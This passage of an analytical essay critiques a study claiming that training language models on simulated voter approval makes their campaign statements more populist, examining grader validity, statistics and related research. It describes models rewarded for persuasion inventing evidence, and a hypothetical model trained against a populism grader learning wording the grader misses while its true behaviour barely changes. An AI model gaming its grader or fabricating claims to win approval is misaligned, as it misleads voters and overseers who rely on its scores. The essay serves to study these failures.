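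GPT-4o might label the first statement not populist because the phrase isn't "charged", and it might label the third populist even though it contains no listed phrase. But those labels would then depend on a definition of populism that the researchers haven't specified. The test also allows only a yes or no answer, so a statement with one slogan counts the same as a furious attack on the elite.

Some of the flagged language may come from the candidates themselves. El and Zou print one example, the biography of David Kustoff, a conservative from Tennessee, which says he will fight regulations that are "crushing small businesses" and is ready to challenge "the way things are done in Washington". A model that followed the instruction to stay faithful would probably repeat some of this. GPT-4o had the biography but didn't have to judge whether the populism was new, so the starting share of 27%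 may partly measure how the candidates describe themselves.

### The "radical progressive left"

The paper's main example of rising populism comes from three statements for the same candidate. In the untrained model's statement, he is a "powerful defender of our Constitution". In the two statements generated after training, one for each kind, he opposes "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou interpret this as the "us versus them" division that is central to populism.

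The phrase on its own isn't populist under the people-against-elite definition. A coder might give it 0.7 out of 1 for Manichaean framing, but only about 0.1 each for people-centrism and anti-elitism, because the phrase doesn't praise the people or present the progressive left as powerful and self-serving. The minimum of the three scores is 0.1, though the rest of the statement could raise that minimum.

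The phrase is closer to demagoguery because it accuses a whole political camp of an assault instead of disputing a particular policy. But one phrase isn't enough to show that the candidate offers hostility in place of a policy.

The two trained versions came from separate training runs but use the same eight words. The words were most likely in the candidate's biography, though similar training could also have produced similar wording. If the model copied them, it learned to select the most combative line from its source rather than to invent enemies. Comparing each statement with its biography would show whether the model copied the words or invented them.

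GPT-4o may also grade the two parties differently. A fair grader should treat "the radical right's assault on our Constitution" the same way as this example, but El and Zou report a single populism figure for all candidates. If GPT-4o flagged attacks on the left more readily than attacks on the right, that figure could rise because training made Republican statements more combative, even if Democratic statements had changed just as much.

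### What twenty texts can validate

To validate the grader, El and Zou labelled 20 statements by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. They report 10 true positives, 8 true negatives, 2 false positives and no false negatives, for an F1 of 0.91.

If these numbers are taken at face value, recall is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The true share of populist statements is then (share flagged − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20). For Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, the published share rises from 26.7% to 30.0%, while the corrected share rises from 8.4% to 12.5%. The corrected relative increase is about 50%, four times the published figure.

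That might look like stronger evidence for the study's conclusion, but two errors in ten texts say very little about the false-alarm rate. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%, and the corrected shares change enormously within it:

| False-alarm rate | Populist before training | Populist after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 16% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 50% |
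| 26% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 480% |
| 51% | Impossible | Impossible | None |

A false-alarm rate of 51% is impossible because GPT-4o would have flagged far more than 27% of the statements. The increase in percentage points varies less, from 3.5 to 4.5 in the possible rows. But every row assumes that training left the false-alarm rate unchanged. If the true share stayed at 8.4% and the false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 23.6%, GPT-4o would flag 30.0% of the trained model's statements without any increase in populism. One new but harmless slogan could cause that rise in false alarms. To tell a false-alarm rate of 20% from one of 24%, researchers would need to label about 1,700 non-populist statements from each version of the model.

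The F1 of 0.91 also overstates how well GPT-4o performs on the campaign statements, because half of the 20 texts were populist. If only 8.4% of the statements are populist and the false-alarm rate is 20%, fewer than a third of the statements GPT-4o flags are populist, and the F1 is about 0.48.

It isn't clear that the two errors were false alarms. El and Zou write that they selected 10 positive and 10 negative examples for each kind of misalignment and then labelled them by hand, which suggests that they used GPT-4o's labels to select the texts. If so, GPT-4o should have flagged exactly 10 texts, but the published counts imply that it flagged 12. The counts fit if El and Zou instead selected 10 texts that people had judged populist and 10 that they hadn't.

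Selecting messages by human label would have taken a lot of reading when faults were rare. For example, GPT-4o flagged only about 1% to 4% of sales pitches for misrepresentation, so finding ten positives might have meant reading hundreds of pitches. The researchers therefore more likely selected by GPT-4o's label, and they may have swapped two columns when they reported the errors.

If so, GPT-4o was right about all 10 statements it flagged and missed 2 populist statements among the 10 it didn't flag. The estimated true share of populist statements is the flagged share plus a fifth of the rest, or 41% before training and 44% after. The same 20 texts can therefore support an estimated share before training of either 8% or 41%.

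A much larger validation sample could settle the error rates, but it could not show whether the question measures populism. El and Zou don't describe a separate definition for the human labels. If the people who labelled the texts looked for the same charged phrases as GPT-4o, their agreement with it shows only that it can find those phrases.

### Three runs of the grader

GPT-4o graded the same statements in all three runs, so the similar shares show only how consistent its grading is. For untrained Qwen with biographical voters, the shares were 26.54%, 26.49% and 27.03%. El and Zou describe their results as robust because of this similarity.

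GPT-4o wasn't always that consistent. Its three runs on the same statements from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning ranged from 29.20% to 31.35%.

In an appendix, the researchers divide each rise by the standard deviation across runs. The average for populism with biographical voters is 7.07 standard deviations, but this overstates the strength of the evidence. The calculation leaves out most of the uncertainty, because the variation from one statement to another is much larger than the variation in GPT-4o's answers.

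A standard comparison treats the 1,024 statements before training and the 1,024 after it as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is

√[0.2669 × 0.7331 / 1,024 + 0.3001 × 0.6999 / 1,024] = 0.0199

or about 2 percentage points. Dividing the rise of 3.3 points by this gives a z of about 1.7, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the rise runs from about −0.6 to 7.2 points. Llama's two increases with biographical voters have z values of only about 0.8 and 1.0. Among the eight comparisons, just the two for Qwen with demographic voters pass 1.96, at about 3.0 and 2.7, and those are the ones that benefit from a low baseline.

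This calculation may be too strict, because both versions of the model wrote for the same candidates. A paired analysis looks only at candidates whose label changed:

z = (newly flagged − no longer flagged) / √(newly flagged + no longer flagged)

The numerator for Qwen is about 34. If the labels before and after training were unrelated, about 417 candidates would have changed label, and z would again be 1.7. If the biographies largely determined the labels and only 200 candidates had changed label, z would be 2.4. El and Zou report only the totals, but anyone with the individual labels could calculate z in minutes.

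### Evidence in the study's favour

Scores rose in all eight comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because each baseline is used in two of them, and an unusually low baseline would make both show a rise. It is therefore fairer to treat the results as four groups of three, each with one baseline and two trained models. If training had no effect, the baseline would score lowest in its group a third of the time, so the chance of it scoring lowest in all four groups would be 1 in 81. That is still fairly strong evidence that something changed, though weaker than the 1 in 256 chance that would apply if all eight comparisons were independent.

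Combining the two experiments also reduces the problem of the unstable baselines. Qwen's two baselines average 25.3%, and its four trained versions average 29.7%. For Llama, the averages are 21.9% and 24.4%. If we treat all the statements as independent, the differences have z values of about 3.7 and 2.2. These values don't account for differences between training runs, and the study apparently has only one run for each combination of model, method and voters.

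Of the five kinds of misalignment the researchers measured, only populism and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in all eight comparisons. Invented numbers in campaign statements, for instance, became less common when Qwen learned from demographic voters through rejection fine-tuning.

So training probably made the models write more of whatever GPT-4o was flagging. The weakest step is inferring populism from those flags, and the high z values for Qwen don't support that inference.

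### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the populism result. The 2026 listing for El and Zou's paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, gives the same headline figures and still pairs Llama's vote gain with Qwen's populism figure.

In the closest later experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and a smaller model to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The reward depended on how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, the models went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six.

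This supports the general idea that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage bad conduct. The measurement is also more reliable than asking about charged phrases, because a grader can check each claim against a fixed list of evidence for the case. But Wei and colleagues didn't measure populism, and a model that learns to invent evidence won't necessarily learn to praise the people or attack an elite.

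Other competitive settings give mixed results. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI sellers were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for karma, a score for popular posts, and the three that made the fewest harmful choices finished in the top three. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. Whether competition rewards bad conduct therefore seems to depend on the audience and the rules.

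### A better version of the test

A new experiment could keep the biographies and both training methods but replace the question about phrases. The grader would use a full codebook and short anchor texts to score people-centrism, anti-elitism and Manichaean framing separately. The researchers would use the lowest of the three scores as the populism score, and they would score the biographies the same way.

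GPT-4o is a questionable choice of grader because it comes from the same developer as GPT-4o-mini, which played the voters, so the two may judge campaign language by similar standards. DeepSeek comes from a different developer than the models that played the voters and wrote the statements. In Jung and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek with reasoning gave Erdoğan's campaign speech an average of 1.72, compared with 2 from the human coders. Cheaper models can be much worse: the small model GPT-oss-20b averaged 0.60 on that speech, with five scores ranging from 0.2 to 1.4. The researchers would have to validate any grader on the new statements, with separate error rates for each party and for statements from before and after training.

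The simulated voters also need improvement, because neither of El and Zou's audiences had assigned party loyalties. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving a simulated person partisan views considerably changed which political messages the model endorsed, and that right-leaning personas gave the most support to messages with persuasion techniques. A realistic mix of partisans might therefore reward different rhetoric. Testing with real voters would be better still. El and Zou tested human preferences only for sales pitches, where people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. That result doesn't show that the campaign statements would win more human votes.

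The original experiment compared the trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained without the votes. It therefore can't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of training a model on its own writing. Such training can make a model repeat phrases it already uses often, even if nobody has voted for them. Control models would receive the same training on statements chosen at random instead of by vote. The researchers could also check whether winning statements in the training data were more populist than losing ones. Wei and colleagues did something similar for 42 persuasion strategies, measuring how strongly each was associated with changes in the juror's belief after adjusting for differences between cases.

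If the true rise is 3.3 points, an unpaired comparison with 1,024 statements per version has less than a 40% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance requires about 2,900 per version. CampaignView has 5,114 biographies, so about 3,000 remain after the original experiment, and a paired analysis would need fewer statements. Repeating the training is also practical. El and Zou report that one run takes one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so ten runs for each combination of model and method would take 40 to 80 hours. The models that write the statements would probably have to be open-weight again, because OpenAI's service rejected the researchers' attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election content.

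The results might look like these invented averages, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Version of the model | People-centrism | Anti-elitism | Populism (average of the minimum scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trained on statements chosen at random | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trained on winning statements | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Here the voters rewarded praise of the people, but half of the increase in people-centrism would have happened without their votes. Populism didn't rise. GPT-4o's original question could still have shown an increase, because "fight for the people" is one of its examples.

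## Deciding what a score justifies

Suppose researchers ran the better version of El and Zou's experiment and found that training on votes made a model's statements more populist. They would have described how the statements changed, but to call the change a fault in the model, they would also have to explain what is wrong with populism, and political theorists disagree about that.

El and Zou accept that populism can express what the public really feels. They still count it as misalignment because populist messages often oversimplify difficult issues, erode trust in institutions and increase polarisation.

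### Are these objections to populism?

This invented message comes from a county where a landfill has contaminated the wells:

> The commissioners have known about the poison in our wells for six years. They hid the tests to protect their friends at the landfill company, because people like that have only ever looked after each other. The honest people of this county want one thing, and on Tuesday they'll get their county back.

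The message is simple, but so is "I'll clean the wells and cut your taxes", which isn't populist. The message would be just as populist if the candidate also published a forty-page clean-up plan. Its populist claim that the honest people of the county want one thing does oversimplify, because it leaves out residents who work at the landfill and want it to stay open. Coders could record directly whether a message mentions that citizens disagree and whether it mentions what a proposal would cost. Many ordinary campaign messages would score poorly on both.

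Whether the message damages trust unfairly depends on the facts. Voters have good reason to trust the commissioners less if county records show that they hid the tests, but not if there were no tests and the candidate made up the accusation. A coder would give the message the same populism score in both cases because the words are the same. El and Zou object to portraying institutions as corrupt "even when such claims lack factual basis". This is largely an objection to falsehood, which fact-checkers can measure. They also mention minority groups, but attacks on a minority aren't anti-elitism, and the demagoguery items already cover such attacks.

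Fact-checking can't cover the whole message, though. No record would settle whether "people like that" have only ever looked after each other, and such a sweeping charge may damage trust more than a specific one.

Polarisation is most closely connected to populism, because a populist speaker by definition divides society into two camps. But how much this affects readers, and whether it affects them more than an ordinary attack on a rival party does, are empirical questions.

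### The dispute over populism and democracy

Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, theorists of the discursive school, wouldn't accept polarisation as an objection to populism. In Axel Mueller's summary, their tradition holds that conflict between the people and those in power is part of the nature of politics, and that populist movements let people dominated by the existing order act as a sovereign people again. But some scholars in this tradition regret that a people united in this way leaves little room for pluralism.

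Jan-Werner Müller sees that loss of pluralism as the main danger because it leaves populists' opponents no legitimate place in politics. Schedler adds that populists who claim to be the only honest politicians may use this claim to take over public institutions and ignore public debate.

Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser think populism can both correct and threaten democracy. Populists can bring neglected groups and issues into politics, but they can also weaken courts and minority rights. Axel Mueller denies that populism corrects democracy, even one that consists of little more than elections, and observes that few populist governments have left institutions such as independent courts and the free press intact.

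Schedler gives the example of Bernardo Arévalo, the president of Guatemala, who describes the country's political elite as corrupt and undemocratic. This is typical populist language, but scholars and outside observers describe that elite in the same way, so they regard Arévalo as a democratic reformer rather than a dangerous populist. A developer who treated such language as a fault wherever it appeared would have to count it against Arévalo's speeches too.

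Most of this debate is about movements and governments. Huber warns in *Populism and Democracy on the Individual Level* that researchers know much less about individuals and often assume that findings about populist parties and leaders apply to them. A paragraph written by a language model can't close a newspaper or dismiss a judge as a government can, so its effects on readers are better evidence of whether it does harm.

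### What populist messages do to readers

Populist messages seem to win some votes, but probably not because of their anti-elitism. *Populism and Vote Choice*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies from ten countries, found that messages combining people-centrism with anti-elitism raised support for a candidate by an average of 4 percentage points. People-centrism alone raised support by 5 points, while anti-elitism alone made no clear difference (a fall of 1 point, with a standard error of 2). The effect of anti-elitism alone ranged from a gain of 22 points in one American study to a loss of 19 in a German one. If real voters mostly reward people-centrism, training a model to win their approval may increase people-centrism more than anti-elitism.

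Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil (2025), in *Winning Votes and Changing Minds*, found instead that populist arguments slightly reduced support for a candidate. They showed 8,890 people in the UK an argument from an invented candidate and randomly varied whether it was populist. The populist versions lowered support by 0.06 standard deviations and were no better than the plain ones at changing people's views on the issue. But populist arguments were more persuasive than plain ones among people who already liked the candidate, and less persuasive among people who didn't. The populist arguments contained all three components of populism and used words such as "useless" for the elite, which may be why they did worse than the messages in the meta-analysis.

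Populism may also persuade a few more people to vote. *What is populism actually good for* (Kustov and Dai, 2026) describes an American experiment in which participants could choose between two candidates or abstain. Having at least one populist candidate reduced abstention by about 1.5 percentage points, mainly among people with populist attitudes who already agreed with the candidate's policies. Policy mattered far more, as people were 27 points more likely to vote if a candidate shared their position.

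The evidence on polarisation is thinner. Nai and Maier (2025), in *Polarized Populists*, had 1,081 Americans read about a fictional Republican's speech and measured how much they favoured their own party over the other, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who read an uncivil populist attack on a Democrat scored 0.21 points higher than those who read a positive message. For uncivil attacks overall, the difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Since about half of the uncivil attacks were populist, these averages imply that the non-populist ones had almost no effect.

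So the populist element may have mattered, although Nai and Maier didn't test this difference directly. Their populist attack called the opponent "just another example of Washington elite" but didn't contrast that elite with a good people, so at most it tested anti-elitism. Tavits and colleagues also think there is limited evidence linking particular elements of populist rhetoric to polarisation. *How (Not) to Treat Populist* reports experimental evidence that anti-populist rhetoric also increases polarisation and helps populists win votes. A model that lectured its users about populism might therefore have the same effects.

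*The bi-directional relationship between perceived populist ad exposure and trust in democracy* (2026) followed voters through Belgium's 2024 election campaign, with 891 people in the final survey. Voters who reported seeing more populist advertisements trusted democracy less afterwards, and lower trust also predicted later reports of seeing more of them. The study did not assign advertisements at random, and distrustful people may simply notice them more. Baccini, Hicks and Rettl (2025), in *Populism and Political Trust*, argue that left-wing populist parties in Latin America increase trust in institutions among their own voters, especially when in power. But their explanation relies on redistribution as well as rhetoric.

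*A populist incitement* (2026), with experiments in Argentina, Czechia, Germany and Italy, found only marginal evidence that populists' attacks in general increase their followers' support for political violence, but uncivil attacks were associated with a slight increase. This is another reason to measure hostility separately from populism.

These average effects could add up if one model wrote for thousands of campaigns, but they are too small and too mixed to justify treating every populist sentence as harmful.

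### Who asked for the populism?

The same score can mean different things in different situations. Suppose a model writes three texts about the contaminated wells, and each scores 1.5 out of 2.

A campaign worker asked for the first text, a populist speech, and the model did its job by writing it. Kustov and Dai measured populism in 4,314 US presidential campaign speeches from 1952 to 2016 and found that candidates of both parties used more of it when they were behind in the polls, so choosing populist rhetoric is an ordinary campaign decision. The model would be at fault if it invented the hidden tests, blamed the poison on immigrants, or wrote rousing populist speeches for one party and feeble ones for the other.

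The second text answers a voter who asked what each candidate would do about the wells. A score of 1.5 is a serious fault here, even if every fact is correct, because the voter asked for information and got a campaign speech. The rhetoric may also spread. In an experiment by Busby and colleagues (2025) with more than 18,000 people in over 100 countries, populist framing consistently made participants' language more populist.

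The third text comes from a model that its developer tuned for voters' approval. El and Zou's strongest argument applies here. They object to a model using populist rhetoric "simply because" it increases approval, regardless of whether it is true or how it affects democracy. Politicians also say what voters like to hear, and democracy partly depends on it, but voters can hold a politician responsible for a change of tone. If the change happened during a model's training, the candidate may not know about it and may ask for a plain statement but get a populist one. The important figure is therefore the increase over the untrained and control models, not the score of 1.5.

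A company can also restrict election work without judging anyone's rhetoric. OpenAI did this when it blocked El and Zou's fine-tuning job on election content. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. A rule based on subject matter is easier to apply than one based on populism. But it prevents a candidate from training a model to write plain, accurate statements, and it can't stop anyone from training an open-weight model, as El and Zou did.

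### A reporting format

Because the same score can be acceptable in one situation and a fault in another, researchers should report the situations separately and give readers enough detail to judge the measurement. Here is how they might describe a test of Heron, an invented model:

| Item | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Definition | A good people against a corrupt elite; the overall score is the lowest of three component scores, each from 0 to 2 |
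| Prompts | 2,000 for each situation, covering 40 local issues; half of the campaign requests come from each political side; full text published |
| Refusals | 2% of requests for populism from each side; none in other situations |
| Grader | A model from another developer, with its version and settings recorded |
| Human check | Two coders scored 300 texts from each situation; alpha was 0.80 for people-centrism, 0.83 for anti-elitism and 0.70 for Manichaean framing |
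| Populist statements that the grader found | 84% on the left, 86% on the right |
| Other statements that it wrongly flagged | 4% on the left, 10% on the right |
| Human baseline | 600 passages from candidates' websites on the same issues, published from 2018 to 2022 and scored by the same coders |

The results would go in a second table. The populism scores are averages corrected with the human-coded sample, with margins of error of 0.04 or less. People checked the last two rows by hand.

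| | Campaign statement, populism not requested | Campaign statement, populism requested | Answer to a voter's neutral question | Candidates' own websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-centrism | 0.62 | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Anti-elitism | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Manichaean framing | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Populism (average of the lowest scores) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demagogic texts | 1% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
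| Texts with a false claim | 4% | 12% | 1% | 5% |

When nobody asks for populism, Heron's messages praise the people slightly more than real candidates' messages do but attack elites less. Its answers to voters contain almost no populism. The populism scores therefore give its developer little reason to change the model.

False claims, however, are three times as common when a campaigner requests populism, perhaps because Heron invents evidence against the people it attacks. The developer should find out whether this is the cause and correct the problem, which it can do without making Heron refuse populist requests. The 6% of requested statements that are demagogic also need attention, since the campaigners asked for populism, not scapegoating.

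Given the error rates in the first table, if 10% of left-wing messages and 15% of right-wing messages were flagged, the true shares would be about 7.5% and 6.6%, which are too close to show a difference.

The report sets no pass mark because any single limit would lead to bad decisions. With a limit of 0.5, Heron would fail for giving campaigners the populism they requested. A model that scored 0.4 when answering voters' neutral questions would pass, although it was giving campaign rhetoric to people who had only asked for information.

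### Training a model to lower its score

El and Zou suggest that graders could help detect and suppress misaligned behaviour during training, but warn that no single grader can catch all of it. Training Heron until its populism score falls could therefore leave some misaligned behaviour undetected.

A model that loses points for certain phrases can learn to avoid them while still setting a good people against a self-serving elite. Instead of "The system is rigged and the people must take it back from the elite", Heron might write, "The folks in the nice offices have always taken care of each other. Everyone who works for a living knows whose county this is." A grader that relies on familiar words could miss the populism in the second version. If the developer used the same grader to check the result, the training would appear to have worked.

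Training could also make the model worse at expressing legitimate complaints, and people with complaints against the powerful would lose most. Suppose a court has found that two building inspectors took bribes from a landlord, and a tenant asks Heron for help with a letter to the newspaper. An accurate letter would say that the inspectors took the money and left families in unsafe homes. After training, Heron might write that "residents have raised concerns about the inspection process", which would score lower on anti-elitism but leave out who did what.

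Theuwis and Kindt argue in *Populist attitudes as thermometers of democratic quality* that populist attitudes respond to perceived improvements in democracy and can therefore help show how well it is working. Softening people's complaints would hide some of that information without improving democracy.

A low score doesn't guarantee respect for pluralism, because a model could switch to elitism and, for example, tell tenants to leave housing to the experts. If the grader wrongly flags one side's statements more often, as it does with Heron's right-wing ones, training on its scores will soften that side's language more.

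To detect these problems, the developer needs human coders and a set of documented accusations that played no part in the training. The results might look like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Populism when requested, according to the grader used in training | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Populism when requested, according to human coders | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Documented accusations that the model states clearly | 95% | 60% |

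The grader's scores fall by 0.60 but the coders' scores fall by only 0.15, so most of the apparent improvement comes from wording that the grader doesn't detect. The model has also become much less likely to make true accusations. The developer would do better to train directly against false claims and scapegoating, and to reward the model for stating documented wrongdoing plainly. Those measures can fail in similar ways, so they also need independent checks, but a model that learned what they were meant to teach could still help the tenant.
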